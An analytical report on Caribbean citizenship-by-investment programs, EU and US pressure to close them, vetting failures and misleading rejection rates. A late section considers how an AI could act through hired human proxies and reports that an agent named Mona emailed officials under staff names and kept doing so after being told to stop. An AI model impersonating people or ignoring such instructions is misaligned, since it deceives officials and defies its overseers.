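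Later in August, a federal judge in New York struck down a separate US ban on immigrant visas for nationals of 75 countries, according to the Jamaica Observer's *US judge strikes down Trump’s 75-country immigrant visa ban* (2026). The ruling did not end the restrictions on Antigua and Dominica, which rest on the December proclamation.

### Europe's new ground for suspension

The EU took seven years from first questioning Vanuatu's program to removing the country from the visa-free list, and much of its case was about poor vetting. A change in the visa suspension mechanism has made such cases easier to bring. Since 31 December 2025, the EU has been able to suspend visa-free travel, without showing that a country's checks are weak, because the country grants citizenship for "pre-determined payments or investments" to people without "any genuine link" to it.

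At the same time, lawmakers added other grounds, including serious flaws in a country's document security, visa rules so different from Europe's that they could increase illegal migration, and a breakdown in relations, for example over human rights violations.

The visa rules' wording on passport sales closely follows the Commission's case against Malta. The Court of Justice ruled against Malta without adopting the Commission's idea of a genuine link, but the visa rules now include it. The Caribbean governments could perhaps comply by requiring applicants to live in the country first. Someone who had lived in Grenada for several years before becoming a citizen would surely have a genuine link to it, whatever they had paid. But few people would pay US$200,000 for a passport if they had to live there that long, and Malta's experience suggests that a token stay would not be enough.

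The EU can suspend visa-free travel for a country that runs a citizenship-by-investment scheme, but it does not have to. In January 2026, Commission officials told member states that running such a scheme was a "potential ground" for suspension. They also described how they might apply suspension to Georgia, whose government they accused of going backwards on fundamental rights. The first phase could cover only holders of diplomatic, service and official passports. The EU could then extend the suspension and finally require visas from all Georgians.

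The European Commission's slides, *8th Commission Report under the Visa Suspension Mechanism* (2026), do not set out phases for the Caribbean, but they already anticipate the programs' closure. They tell the five countries to vet applicants properly "pending the discontinuation of those schemes". The slides date from five months before the Commission wrote to the governments.

The European Commission had made similar demands in the Balkans. Albania had suspended its plans for an investor scheme, and the Commission wanted it to repeal the law behind them. It told North Macedonia to abolish its scheme. The new rule may be harder to apply to Serbia, which has no set price for citizenship and so may not count as having an investor scheme. Since 2022, Serbia has given citizenship to more than 200 Russians "in the interest" of the country without requiring them to live there, and the risk for Europe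 could be just as great.

### The letters of June 2026

On 25 June 2026, European Commissioner Magnus Brunner wrote to Browne asking Antigua to phase out its program by 1 June 2028. If it refused, its citizens could lose visa-free travel to the Schengen area, the European countries that have mostly abolished border checks between them. The other four governments received letters too.

The Antiguan government disclosed the demand, and SKNVibes' *EU Reportedly Urges Caribbean CBI States to End Programmes* (2026) reports its account. Brunner offered a transition of about two years and asked for several interim measures by September 2026, including permanently excluding applicants under EU sanctions and strengthening vetting for applicants of every nationality.

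Excluding applicants already under sanctions is easy to defend but would not catch many of the buyers who later caused embarrassment. The EU sanctioned Albert Avdolyan, for example, ten years after he became a Maltese citizen. Stronger vetting would help more, but the Commission had already decided that no amount of vetting would make the programs acceptable in the long run.

The Antiguan government objected that under the new rules, having a program was enough to justify suspension, regardless of how rigorous the checks were. Browne said Antigua would not abandon its program unilaterally. The government preferred to negotiate under the Samoa Agreement, the treaty that governs the EU's relations with African, Caribbean and Pacific countries.

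In August the five countries were preparing a joint reply and a diplomatic mission to Brussels, according to Caribbean News Digital's *Unión Europea exige a cinco naciones del Caribe eliminar los programas*. Some immigration specialists expected a compromise that would keep the programs but make checks stricter. Others warned that Europe now rejected the sale of passports altogether. By November each government had taken a different position.

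| Country | Response to the EU | US measures in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Antigua and Barbuda | Refused to close alone; wanted other income first | Entry restrictions and visa bond |
| Dominica | Defended the program and sought a deal | Entry restrictions and visa bond |
| Grenada | Passed a law to make its program more transparent | Visa bond |
| St Kitts and Nevis | Agreed to close by 1 January 2030 | Neither |
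| St Lucia | Sent a written reply | Neither |

Grenada's response was the least likely to satisfy the Commission. Its parliament passed the law after receiving the ultimatum, according to Grenada Chronicle's *Moves to strengthen oversight, transparency and regional cooperation with CBI programmes* (2026). More transparency would help outsiders judge the program, but the Commission mainly objects to the program's existence.

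### What the governments would lose

Revenue from citizenship sales averaged 6.5 percent of gross domestic product across the five countries from 2019 to 2023, according to *歐盟限加勒比海五國 2028 年前終止「黃金護照」計畫* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report citing Businessday NG. In Antigua, the sales supplied as much as 60 percent of the government's non-tax revenue, which includes fees and charges. Their share of Antigua's whole budget would be much lower, because most governments raise far more from taxes than from other sources.

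Browne put the potential loss at more than US$100 million a year. He called the programs "critical financial infrastructure" (in translation) that Antigua could not easily give up without a reliable replacement. His government says the money has paid for hospitals, schools, infrastructure and disaster recovery.

Dominica's government made much the same case, saying that passport income funds the country's recovery, according to The Rio Times' *Dominica Defends Passport Sales Amid EU Push* (2026). Passport sales equaled a third of Dominica's gross domestic product in 2016, and if they are still near that level, the country may have the most to lose.

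St Lucia reported much less, with its program earning EC$65 million (about US$24 million) in the year before its reply to the EU, according to The Rio Times' *St. Lucia Replies to EU Over Passport Sales* (2026). That equals only 120 donations at the regional minimum of US$200,000, yet the Commission recorded 4,304 applications to St Lucia in 2024. One possible explanation is that many buyers invested in property, so their money went to developers instead of the treasury. Some applications may also have been waiting for a decision, and some buyers may have paid less than the official price, as some did in St Kitts.

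Passports cost these governments very little to produce, so no ordinary export can quickly replace the income from selling them. That income is also unreliable. Applications to St Kitts fell from 1,987 in 2023 to 223 in 2024, before Europe had threatened any closures. A government that builds its budget on passport sales relies on foreign buyers, who may lose interest, and on foreign governments, which can change their visa rules.

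### St Kitts agrees to close

Three days after Prime Minister Terrance Drew announced the closure on 13 November 2026, the investment unit was still accepting applications and working with the EU on a timetable, according to EconoTimes' *St. Kitts and Nevis Plans CBI Phase-Out* (2026). The terms followed on 26 November in the St Kitts and Nevis Prime Minister’s Office's *Saint Kitts and Nevis secures 2030 wind-down of its Citizenship by Investment* (2026):

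- **31 January 2029** is the last day for new applications.
- **31 December 2029** is the last day for processing them.
- **1 January 2030** is the date by which the program must have closed.

St Kitts got 19 more months than the Commission had first offered, and can keep taking applications for more than two years after the agreement. The government promised not to lower its prices, investment minimums or due diligence standards during that time, and said it would keep the safeguards agreed with the EU.

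The prime minister's office said the decision concerned travel to Europe but was also meant to protect the country's links with correspondent banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, on which card payments, remittances and imports depend. Antigua's account of the EU letter mentions visas but no threat to banking. However, banks can withdraw services without a government order, as an Australian bank did when it stopped handling payments for Vanuatu's citizenship agents.

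St Kitts had other reasons to worry about its reputation. Ireland, an EU member that sets its own visa rules, had begun requiring visas from St Kitts citizens. In April 2026 the US State Department offered up to US$4 million for information leading to the arrest of Daren Li, a citizen of China and St Kitts accused of laundering money from cryptocurrency scams. A British court sentenced Qian Zhimin to 11 years in prison for laundering the proceeds of a fraud on more than 130,000 Chinese investors. She had reportedly travelled on a St Kitts passport. Abel described both cases but noted that such people are a small fraction of buyers.

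The EU offered help as well as threats. The prime minister's office said talks had begun on European support for geothermal energy, digital connectivity and other projects under Global Gateway, the EU's program for investment abroad. The office did not give a sum.

#### What closing will and won't change

The closure will not affect existing citizens, according to the St. Kitts and Nevis Citizenship Unit's *The Citizenship Unit Confirms Programme Timeline to 2030* (2026). Anyone who has bought citizenship, or buys it before the program closes, will keep it. If Europe leaves St. Kitts on its visa-free list in return for the closure, all these citizens will be able to visit Europe without a visa.

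Suspending visa-free travel would have required everyone with a St Kitts passport to get a visa, so European officials could have assessed each past buyer before they travelled. The agreement spares ordinary citizens of St Kitts this requirement, but the EU gives up a check on past buyers to stop new ones. The European Commission estimates that the five Caribbean programs have issued 107,625 passports.

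The long timetable could lead to less careful checks on applicants. Agents can use the final date as a sales pitch, and the unit could receive a rush of applications in January 2029 that it must finish by December. Montenegro ended its program in 2022, but its officials made 1,282 decisions to grant citizenship in 2024, 83 percent more than in 2023, and were still processing 29 applications in April 2025.

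The agreement could also help St Kitts compete. If the EU suspended visa-free travel for the other four in 2028, St Kitts would have the only Caribbean passport for sale with visa-free access to the Schengen area, and would have several months left to sell it. The other governments therefore have a reason to ask for the same terms. By Browne's figure, 19 extra months of sales would be worth about US$160 million to Antigua.

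### Is the EU's demand fair?

The best argument for the EU's position is that European officials should decide who enters Europe. The EU requires visas from Syrian, Iraqi and Chinese citizens because it wants to assess them individually before they arrive. When Dominica sells one of them a passport, it in effect makes that decision for the EU, in return for a large payment. In 2024, most successful applicants in the four countries that reported nationalities came from countries whose citizens need visas for the EU. As with Vanuatu, better vetting would not return the decision to European officials.

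The Commission also cites the large number of applications, short processing times, and rejection rates as low as 1.7 percent in Antigua in 2024. These are reasons to distrust the vetting, but they are less important to the demand for closure than they may seem, because a program with a high rejection rate would still have to close. The Commission also wanted St Kitts to close its program, which rejected 98 applications in 2024 and received only 223.

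The EU can also argue that it is applying its own standard abroad, since it would be odd to forbid Malta to sell citizenship while admitting people without visas on passports that Antigua sells for less. The cases differ somewhat, because Malta had treaty obligations to the other member states and its citizenship gave buyers much more than short visits to the EU.

The European Commission has published very little evidence that the Caribbean programs have caused harm. Its report on the five programs does not identify any buyer who used a Caribbean passport to commit a crime in Europe. The Commission wrote that no such program "can be considered risk-free", though tourist visas also carry risk. It may have evidence that it cannot publish, but outsiders have to judge the danger from the programs' procedures and from cases that journalists and prosecutors have uncovered.

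The threatened penalty is also poorly targeted because, like Britain's visa rule for Dominica, it would affect people born on the islands as well as those who bought citizenship. The EU could instead require visas only from the buyers. The Georgian plan shows that the Commission is prepared to treat some passport holders differently from others, and St Kitts must be able to identify its investor citizens if it plans to make them register their biometrics.

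Such a rule would require governments to share buyers' names or mark their passports, and Caribbean courts might object to creating a second class of citizen. But it would deal with the risk the Commission describes without punishing people born on the islands. It would also cover past buyers, which the St Kitts agreement does not.

Withdrawing visa-free travel might not end citizenship sales. Vanuatu's revenue fell after the EU suspended its visa-free access but later reached a record. The Caribbean programs charge more and rely more on visa-free travel as a selling point, so their revenue might not recover as well. A government that needs the income badly enough could still keep selling citizenship and let its citizens apply for visas. It would then have lost its main reason to let the EU influence whom it approves.

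The threat works best on a government that fears for its banks and reputation and stands to gain from an agreement, as St Kitts did. Browne has asked for replacement income, and Dominica wants a deal, so offers of money and time may persuade them where the letters did not. The Commission told Antigua it would consider the government's response in its next report on visa-free countries, due in December 2026. It does not appear to have published that report by 5 December.

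## Where the checks failed and what the figures show

The approvals that later embarrassed governments from St Kitts to Malta went wrong for different reasons, and stricter checks on applicants would have prevented only some of them.

| What went wrong | Examples | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers missed facts on the public record | Garipoglu and Khiti in Vanuatu | Searches of the press in the applicant's language; a fresh search on the day of the decision |
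| Officials had the facts and approved the applicant anyway | Sriram in St Kitts; Lalit Modi in Vanuatu | Decision-makers who do not depend on the sale; written reasons; outside audits |
| The damaging facts did not exist yet | Faouri in Dominica; Avdolyan in Malta | Nothing before the grant |
| The facts were under another name | A fugitive in Cyprus with false papers | Fingerprints; a record of former names |
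| Nobody looked again after the grant | Liu and Tang in Vanuatu | Yearly name searches; checks at renewal |

In the simplest case, the checks missed Hayyam Garipoglu's convictions, which a search of the Turkish press would have turned up. Surak gives a similar example from Cyprus. Jho Low, the alleged mastermind of a huge embezzlement from the Malaysian state fund 1MDB, applied for citizenship there after the allegations had come out. When he applied, he moved €6 million to Cyprus through Deutsche Bank without needing a new identity.

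Better investigators help only if officials act on their findings, but outsiders often find it hard to tell whether investigators missed a fact or officials ignored it. Nobody has published what Dominica's investigators wrote about Asadullah Khalid, the former Afghan intelligence chief whom a diplomat had linked to torture. Antigua's citizenship unit knew about the regulatory cases against Mehul Choksi's company and accepted that they had come to nothing.

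Information can also get lost before it reaches the people who decide. In Cyprus, the cabinet approved applications using one- or two-page reports from an understaffed team at the interior ministry. A committee led by the head of the country's securities regulator found that these reports often left out incriminating information, according to OCCRP's *Cyprus Failed to Act Even When Warned of Shady Passport Buyers*. Hiring another due diligence firm would not have solved this, because the cabinet would still have received only a short summary of its findings.

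The Guardian's Vanuatu list and OCCRP's account of the Dominican fugitives include dates for fifteen buyers. Eight had no known accusation against them when they became citizens, a problem that no check on applicants can fix. Only Garipoglu and Abdul Rahman Khiti clearly had damaging facts on the public record at that point, and the other five cases are uncertain. Journalists picked these people because their stories were interesting, so the proportions do not apply to buyers in general.

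### Records under another name

Besides the case of the man who changed his name by affidavit after becoming a citizen, FATF/OECD describe a second case of identity laundering, which Cyprus provided. A man wanted for fraud abroad obtained a false identity from another country, including a passport and a birth certificate. He used it to buy Cypriot citizenship, so every search on his application used the wrong name. Cyprus later revoked his citizenship.

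Fingerprints might have identified the fugitive, but only if the country that wanted him had his prints and shared them. The other man's name change was a simpler problem, because the Cypriot state had both names on file. It could have printed his former name in the new passport, and a bank could then have searched for both.

Checkers may also look hardest at the wrong member of a family. FATF/OECD say risky applicants often give money to a spouse, who then makes the main application. Portugal noticed this in its residence program, where politicians' spouses applied first and the politicians followed on family reunification permits, expecting easier checks. St Kitts investigates everyone aged sixteen or over on an application, which covers a spouse who applies at the same time but not one left off the form.

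### Matching reforms to failures

The six principles that the Caribbean governments agreed with the US Treasury, such as interviews and shared refusals, mostly deal with facts that already exist when someone applies. None requires anyone to search for a buyer's name again after the buyer becomes a citizen. Independent audits could expose officials who ignore warnings if auditors can compare the investigators' reports with the final decisions.

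The FATF and OECD recommended that governments check investors' names against Interpol and sanctions lists every year, and review medium- and high-risk investors more fully at least every three years, according to Abbas's *How to Interpret the FATF-OECD Report*. A yearly search would probably have found Liu Hong and Tang Ying about 18 months before Vanuatu cancelled their passports.

Monitoring is of limited use if a government can't act on what it finds, as in Vanuatu without a conviction or in Malta once seven years had passed. As a cheaper measure, Surak suggests making banks check passports against a list of revoked ones, as airlines do. This would stop people from opening accounts with cancelled passports, without anyone having to track the passports down.

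### The Commission's figures

The European Commission cited low rejection rates as a reason to doubt the Caribbean checks. The table shows the figures the five governments gave the Commission for its December 2025 report, with applications first and refusals second in each pair.

| Country | Up to 2023 | 2024 | Rejection rate, 2024 | Early 2025 | Passports issued, all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
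| Antigua and Barbuda | 4,332 / 169 | 1,733 / 30 | 1.7% | 78 / 5 | 9,811 |
| Dominica | 17,229 / 630 | 3,893 / 255 | 6.5% | Not given | 48,715 |
| Grenada | 5,847 / 256 | 420 / 93 | 22.1% | 123 / 25 | 22,784 |
| St Kitts and Nevis | 19,655 / 739 | 223 / 98 | 43.9% | 171 / 86 | 56,015 |
| St Lucia | 7,437 / 97 | 4,304 / 227 | 5.3% | 120 / 151 | Not given |

The application figures start in 2015, but Dominica reported refusals only from 2019. Its passport figures start in 2018 and leave out 2022. The figures for early 2025 run to the end of March in Grenada and the end of April elsewhere.

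The Commission's estimate that the five programs had issued 107,625 passports looks too low, because the numbers in its table add up to 137,325 even without St Lucia. The gap of 29,700 is close to the 29,590 passports that Dominica reported for 2018 to 2021. The Commission may have left that entry out of the sum, though the match is not exact.

IMI Daily's *100,000+ Caribbean CBI Passports Since 2014, Rich EU Data Set Reveals*, which summarised the Commission's previous report, lists 204 applications refused by Antigua between 2014 and mid-2024. The newer figures, which cover 2015 to April 2025, also add up to 204. Unless the number of refusals in 2014 happened to equal the number after mid-2024, Antigua either refused nobody in those last ten months or changed its earlier numbers.

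### Why the rejection rates mislead

St Lucia received 120 applications in the first four months of 2025 and refused 151. Dividing refusals by applications gives a rejection rate of 126 percent. At least 31 of the refusals must have been of earlier applications, and probably most were. An application can take months to decide, so when the number of new applications changes quickly, a year's refusals and applications involve different groups of people.

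The refusal rate in St Kitts rose from 3.8 percent in 2015–2023 to 43.9 percent in 2024, mainly because applications fell, so the rise is weak evidence that vetting improved. St Kitts refused 98 applications in 2024, compared with an average of 82 a year before. Applications fell by about 90 percent from their earlier average, to 223, after the government doubled its minimum investment in July 2023. If all 98 refusals had gone to people who applied in 2023, they would have made up 4.9 percent of that year's 1,987 applications.

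IMI Daily's figures imply that St Kitts's refusal rate also jumped within 2024, from 4 percent in the first half of the year (4 refusals for 98 applications received) to 75 percent in the second (94 refusals for 125 applications). The jump suggests that officials were clearing a backlog of old applications.

Dividing refusals by decisions would give a better rate. The governments did not report their decisions, but the passport figures allow a rough estimate. Surak found that an average application covers 2.7 people, so the 6,437 passports that St Kitts issued in 2024 represent about 2,400 approved applications. Adding the 98 refusals gives about 2,500 decisions and a refusal rate of about 4 percent, almost the same as before 2024.

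The same method gives about 5 percent for Grenada, 6 percent for Antigua and 7 percent for Dominica. The large gap between Antigua and St Kitts disappears, and St Kitts goes from the strictest of the four to the most lenient. These estimates are crude because families vary in size, some people wait before getting a passport, and the counts may include renewals. But they are enough to show that the Commission's percentages are not a reliable way to rank the programs.

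St Kitts looks stricter in early 2025. It issued only 734 passports and refused 86 applications, which by the same estimate is about 24 percent of those it decided. Officials may have raised their standards, or they may have left the hardest old files until last, as may have happened in Malta when its first scheme was closing.

A rejection rate also leaves out people who withdrew when asked difficult questions and people whom agents turned away before filing. A program could therefore refuse almost nobody because its agents had already screened out unsuitable applicants.

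### A worked example

Even a perfectly measured rejection rate would not show how well a program checks its applicants. In this invented example, four programs each receive 1,000 applications and, for simplicity, none refuses a suitable person.

| Program | Unfit applicants | Share detected | Applications refused | Unfit people approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| B | 60 | 30% | 18 | 42 |
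| C | 180 | 10% | 18 | 162 |
| D | 500 | 88% | 440 | 60 |

Programs A, B and C all have a rejection rate of 1.8 percent, about the same as Antigua's in 2024. Program A is excellent and program C is very poor, but an outsider who sees only the rate cannot tell them apart. Program D rejects 44 percent of its applicants, like St Kitts, and its checkers are almost as good as program A's. Yet more than one in ten of the people it approves are unfit, compared with one in 500 in program A, because so many of its applicants were unfit.

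The rejection rate is *ud* + (1 − *u*)*f*, where *u* is the share of applicants who are unfit, *d* is the share of unfit applicants whom the checkers detect, and *f* is the share of suitable applicants whom they refuse by mistake. Readers can't calculate these three shares from the published rejection rate alone.

If there is separate evidence of how many applicants were unfit, a low rejection rate limits how many of them a program could have caught. The share caught can't be higher than the rejection rate divided by the unfit share. If 5 percent of Antigua's applicants were unfit and it refused 1.7 percent of all applicants, it caught at most about a third of the unfit ones. By the same reasoning, Vanuatu in 2021 refused at most a fifth of the applicants its own checkers had reportedly flagged. Some of the adverse records may have been trivial, but refusing so few flagged applicants is much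 stronger evidence of weak decisions than a low rejection rate alone.

Governments could estimate how many unfit applicants go undetected by having two firms investigate the same applicants without sharing notes. Suppose Firm X flags 12 unfit people, Firm Y flags 10, and 6 names are on both lists. Firm Y found half of the people on Firm X's list, so it probably finds about half of all unfit applicants. If so, the 10 people it flagged are about half of the total, which would be about 20. Together the two firms found 16 and missed about 4.

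Malta ordered two reports on every applicant, so it could have done this calculation. The result would have been too optimistic if both firms were bound to miss certain applicants, such as those using false names, because the estimate would not include them.

### What Cyprus found in its files

In September 2020, after press reports about questionable buyers, Cyprus opened its citizenship files to a new four-member commission led by Myron Nicolatos, a former president of its Supreme Court. A month later, Al Jazeera released an undercover video of the speaker of parliament and another politician offering to help a fictitious Chinese businessman with a criminal record become a citizen. Both politicians resigned, and the government ended the program. The commission delivered its report of about 780 pages in June 2021.

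The best-known finding is that 53 percent of the 6,779 citizenships Cyprus had granted since 2007 were unlawful, mainly because of a legal mistake rather than poor vetting. The 3,609 unlawful grants went to investors' relatives and to company executives, and no law allowed the government to naturalise them in this way, according to Euronews (2021). Even a relative with a spotless record was counted. Cyprus Mail's figures from the commission's interim report suggest that about 3,500 of the unlawful grants went to relatives.

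This was still a serious government failure. The attorney-general's office had warned in 2015 and 2016 that these grants might be unlawful, but the interior ministry kept making them until the law changed in 2020, as Nicolatos explained in Cyprus Mail's *Interior ministry ignored opinion of the AG, passport inquiry head says* (2021).

The commission examined the files of 3,103 investors and found that about a third, roughly 1,040, did not seem to have met all the formal conditions when they applied. About 12 percent lacked the required home in Cyprus, and 8 percent did not meet the investment or other financial conditions. The details are in Cyprus Mail's *Full text of passport probe conclusions released, criminal investigations set to follow* (2021).

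Failure to meet the program's formal criteria was a poor indicator of risk. The commission classed 199 investors as high-risk, and 28 percent of them had failed to meet the criteria, compared with 33 percent of low-risk investors. The riskier applicants may have had better lawyers. Investigators relying on an audit that only counted missing documents would have focused on the wrong people.

The numbers for suspected wrongdoing are much smaller. The commission recommended revoking citizenship outright in 3 cases and considering it in another 82, together 1.3 percent of all grants. In nine cases the reason was that police in Cyprus or abroad wanted the person. The figures of 53 percent, one third and 1.3 percent are all correct but measure different things. Only the last comes close to measuring how many buyers a good check should have stopped, and it leaves out anyone whose file looked clean.

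The commission also found out how bad approvals happened. The finance ministry checked how much applicants had invested but apparently never linked the amount to the source of the money. It wrongly believed that its minister could waive some conditions. Agents with political connections sometimes used them to press ministries, and even the presidential palace, for faster or more lenient decisions. Ministers did not know which agent was behind each application, so they could not step aside when a relative was involved.

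The government's spokesman replied that the commission had not attributed deceit or a crime to any cabinet. Nicolatos had said that ministers would be criminally liable only if they had acted deliberately and meant to defraud, which his commission had not established. The lack of a proven crime does not show that the checks were adequate.

### Objections to the FATF/OECD study

Much of the general case against the programs rests on the 2023 FATF/OECD study, which both the industry and Surak have criticised. Abbas, writing for a trade publication, complains that readers cannot verify the study's case studies because it usually gives only a country's name as the source. The complaint is fair, since nobody can tell how common the Cypriot cases were or even when they happened. But Cyprus supplied those cases itself, and a government has little reason to invent failures in its own program.

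Abbas also argues that the study lumps good and bad programs together and recommends measures that nearly all citizenship programs already have. The Investment Migration Council's *The FATF/OECD Report on Investment Migration* makes similar points on behalf of the industry, though it welcomes that the study did not call for the programs to close. It is doubtful that nearly all programs have these measures. Turkey, which was approving about 1,000 applications a month in 2021 and may account for half the world's total, uses no private investigators. Programs also don't always apply the rules they have, as Vanuatu's approval of Modi showed.

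The industry's objection about cost is stronger for some measures than for others. Marking passports as purchased, one of the study's suggestions, could create legal trouble and expose honest buyers to suspicion. But a yearly search of sanctions lists costs little compared with a US$250,000 donation and seems very unlikely to make a program unprofitable.

Surak's criticism is almost the opposite of the industry's. Abbas thinks the worst programs give the others a bad name, while Surak thinks FATF/OECD paid too little attention to the worst ones. The Comoros, an island state off East Africa, issued at least 50,000 passports through its scheme between 2008 and 2018, with minimal checks or none. Surak also points to people who buy citizenship outside any official program. In Bulgaria, prosecutors said in 2020 that officials were taking bribes of about €5,000 for false certificates of Bulgarian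 ancestry, which buyers could use to become EU citizens. Local media put the number at around 30 a week, which would be about 1,500 a year, more than Malta usually naturalised through its program.

These comparisons are a good reason not to treat the Caribbean as the centre of the problem, but they are a weak defence of its programs, since corruption in Bulgaria does not improve the checks in Dominica. The official programs are also easier to reform, because a government can change its rules and open its files.

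Surak's stronger argument about identity laundering is that criminals don't depend on it for any of the techniques in FATF's recent reports, which include studies of ransomware financing, the art and antiquities trade, and environmental crime. The Singapore case is consistent with this, since it involved forged evidence of wealth. Surak also found that only 1 percent of main applicants for Britain's investor visa had already bought citizenship or residence elsewhere. However, that count would presumably miss anyone who successfully hid an earlier purchase, and these are the people FATF and the OECD worry about.

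Surak concludes that researchers should stop listing everything that could go wrong and measure the harm that buyers have actually done. Measuring harm would make it easier to judge whether closing a program is worth what it costs the islands. But it would also favour programs whose criminal buyers are best at avoiding detection, unless governments let outsiders examine a random sample of files, including those of buyers nobody suspects.

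## What a bought passport gives a person or AI acting through others

Only a human can buy citizenship. The St Kitts program requires a birth certificate, fingerprints and an interview, and an AI has neither a birth certificate nor fingerprints. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a legal commentary on a site where AI agents hire people, adds that no legal system recognises the agent as a person. An AI, like a company or a foreign state, could therefore use a passport only through a human proxy who applies, signs and travels. A person could apply directly, but may prefer to use a proxy if their own name would fail the checks.

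The passport legally belongs to the proxy, as do the right to live in the country, the right to a hearing before losing citizenship, and any bank account or company share in the proxy's name. The principal gets only what the proxy agrees to do, and the proxy can stop at any time, keep the money or go to the police. Buying the passport may also weaken the principal's control over the proxy, because a proxy who needed help to leave Syria, for example, can leave without it once they have a second citizenship.

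### Travel

A proxy who becomes a citizen of St Kitts can currently make short visits to the Schengen area without a visa. FATF and the OECD add that immigration officers may look less closely at some buyers, and that people with several passports can hide their full travel history from any one country. The principal can then send the proxy to attend a meeting at short notice, look at a property or collect documents.

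However, the principal still can't travel. A fugitive who pays for a cousin's passport can't use it, which is presumably why Choksi and Faouri bought citizenship for themselves.

An AI doesn't need to travel, because it can hire someone who already lives in the right city. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied 303 paid tasks on RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 for AI agents to hire people. The tasks covered 46 countries, and workers could do about 92 percent of them remotely. The site was two weeks old and much of the work was trivial, so this is weak evidence about what an ambitious AI would want, but it suggests that local workers are easy to reach.

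A proxy with an ordinary passport can also travel, applying for visas where necessary. The bought passport spares the proxy those applications and the risk of refusal, unless the proxy's first passport already gives the same visa-free access.

Foreign governments can also withdraw this benefit without the selling country's consent, as Britain did to Dominica and the EU did to Vanuatu. St Kitts now requires existing citizens to register their biometrics, which the principal cannot do for a proxy who doesn't cooperate.

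### Banking

A bought passport may help a proxy from a heavily sanctioned country get past a bank application form that would otherwise have stopped them, or get a lower risk rating. The person or AI directing the proxy can then use the account by telling the proxy whom to pay. American prosecutors alleged that Ali Sadr used St Kitts passports to hide a link to Iran from banks, though a judge dismissed the case and Sadr was acting for his own family's business.

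A proxy who has a widely trusted passport can usually open a bank account at home without buying a second one. Buying a St Kitts passport could make banking harder for the proxy, since the bank might ask why they wanted it.

FATF/OECD suggest that a bank shown a bought passport should routinely ask for the customer's original birth certificate and any passports from the country of origin. The bank could also tag the account, and any company account whose owner registered the company with a bought passport, and review the activity periodically. These measures would reveal most of what a new nationality can hide. But they depend on staff recognising that the passport was bought, and programs do not usually mark it.

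A bank can close an account on suspicion, long before any court convicts the customer. The principal then can't claim the money without admitting whose it was. Revoking the proxy's citizenship has less effect on their banking, because the bank may never hear about it. The FATF and OECD want governments to report withdrawn passports to the international databases of lost and stolen passports, but that helps only if banks can search those databases.

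### Legal identity

A person can also use almost any valid passport as identification when registering a company, renting an office or signing before a notary.

Andon Labs, a startup that lets AI agents run small businesses as experiments, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, although the law required a human notary. An AI in this position needs a human to handle the paperwork, and that person's nationality hardly matters.

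Some official procedures require even less. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) describes a Stockholm café run by Mona, another Andon Labs agent, where people still make the coffee. According to the company's account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona obtained an outdoor seating permit through a police website that did not require BankID, Sweden's electronic identity system. The police had sent back the first application, which included Mona's sketch of a street it had never seen.

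Mona also emailed alcohol licensing officials under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After someone told it to stop, it did the same thing under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona acted much as a hidden principal does, except that the employees had not agreed to be its proxies and it needed only an email account and a colleague's name.

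Citizenship does give a proxy some things that an ordinary foreign passport cannot. Citizens may be able to set up local companies or trusts that are closed to foreigners, and some countries refuse to extradite their own nationals. A few buyers may even get an official post with diplomatic immunity, as FATF/OECD warn. (Dominica gave Ali Reza Monfared a diplomatic passport.)

These rights protect the proxy first. If a foreign court can't reach a fugitive's cousin, the fugitive's money may be safer with the cousin, but it will also be harder to get back if the cousin decides to keep it.

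Legal identity is probably the hardest benefit to withdraw. Revocation is slow, and it does not by itself close companies the proxy has already registered abroad. A principal who wanted the passport only to set up those companies might lose little when the government cancelled it.

### Who would gain from paying US$200,000

Suppose a principal wants two proxies with clean records, a Dane and a Syrian living in Dubai, to each make ten trips a year to the Schengen area for five years. The Dane needs no visas. Suppose the Syrian must apply for a new visa for each trip, each application costs US$1,000 in fees, help and lost time, and consulates refuse one in five. Caribbean citizenship costs either proxy at least US$200,000 before fees and takes several months.

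| | Danish proxy | Syrian proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of visas for 50 planned trips | None | US$50,000 |
| Trips lost to refusals | 0 | 10 |
| Price of citizenship | US$200,000 | US$200,000 |
| What each lost trip must be worth to justify the price | No value is enough | US$15,000 |

The last figure for the Syrian is the price of citizenship minus the US$50,000 saved on visas, divided by the ten lost trips. Political decisions can change this figure. If the EU began requiring visas for holders of the new passport after two years, the purchase would save only US$20,000 and four trips, and each trip would have to be worth US$45,000 to cover the rest of the price.

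The table does not cover banking, where one useful account could be worth more than all fifty trips. The Syrian would have much more to gain there too, though the new passport would still show a Syrian birthplace.

But the principal could more simply hire the Dane, who could start at once. The US$200,000 would pay the Dane US$40,000 a year for five years. It could instead pay for 8,000 small jobs at US$25 each, the median price per worker that Mehta and Deshkumar found on RentAHuman.

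Buying citizenship for the Syrian makes sense mainly if the principal needs this particular person, perhaps because they are a relative, know the business or have already proved trustworthy with money. Criminals and corrupt officials often depend on such people, and relatives tend to come from the same restricted country as the principal. An AI has no relatives, though it could come to depend on a proxy who had worked for it for years. If it were choosing a new proxy, it could choose someone with a better passport.

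### Applicants with someone behind them

The closest official example of a person hiding behind someone else comes from Portugal, which noticed politicians' spouses in its residence program. According to FATF/OECD, Portuguese officials compared this to a familiar money-laundering method, in which a criminal puts assets in the name of a relative, associate or front man.

Marriage gives the spouse reasons to stay loyal to the politician, and a gift between spouses is an ordinary explanation for sudden wealth. But the politician also wanted a residence permit and so had to apply later. Officials could still catch them by checking that second application properly. A principal who never applies avoids this check but doesn't get a permit.

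*Comprehensive Risk Profiles Helped a Citizen by Investment Program Make Informed Decisions*, by the vetting firm BDO, describes more than 20 applicants to a Caribbean citizenship program who worked for the same company and had similar personal profiles. Public records and inquiries on the ground turned up no significant warning signs about most of them.

The company's founder, however, had been named in a criminal investigation, had attracted bad press, and was involved in legal disputes in the British Virgin Islands and the United States. The company had registered in many countries and then left, sometimes because it was forced out and sometimes because the rules were strict. BDO concluded that the applicants were looking for a country where the company and its staff could settle securely.

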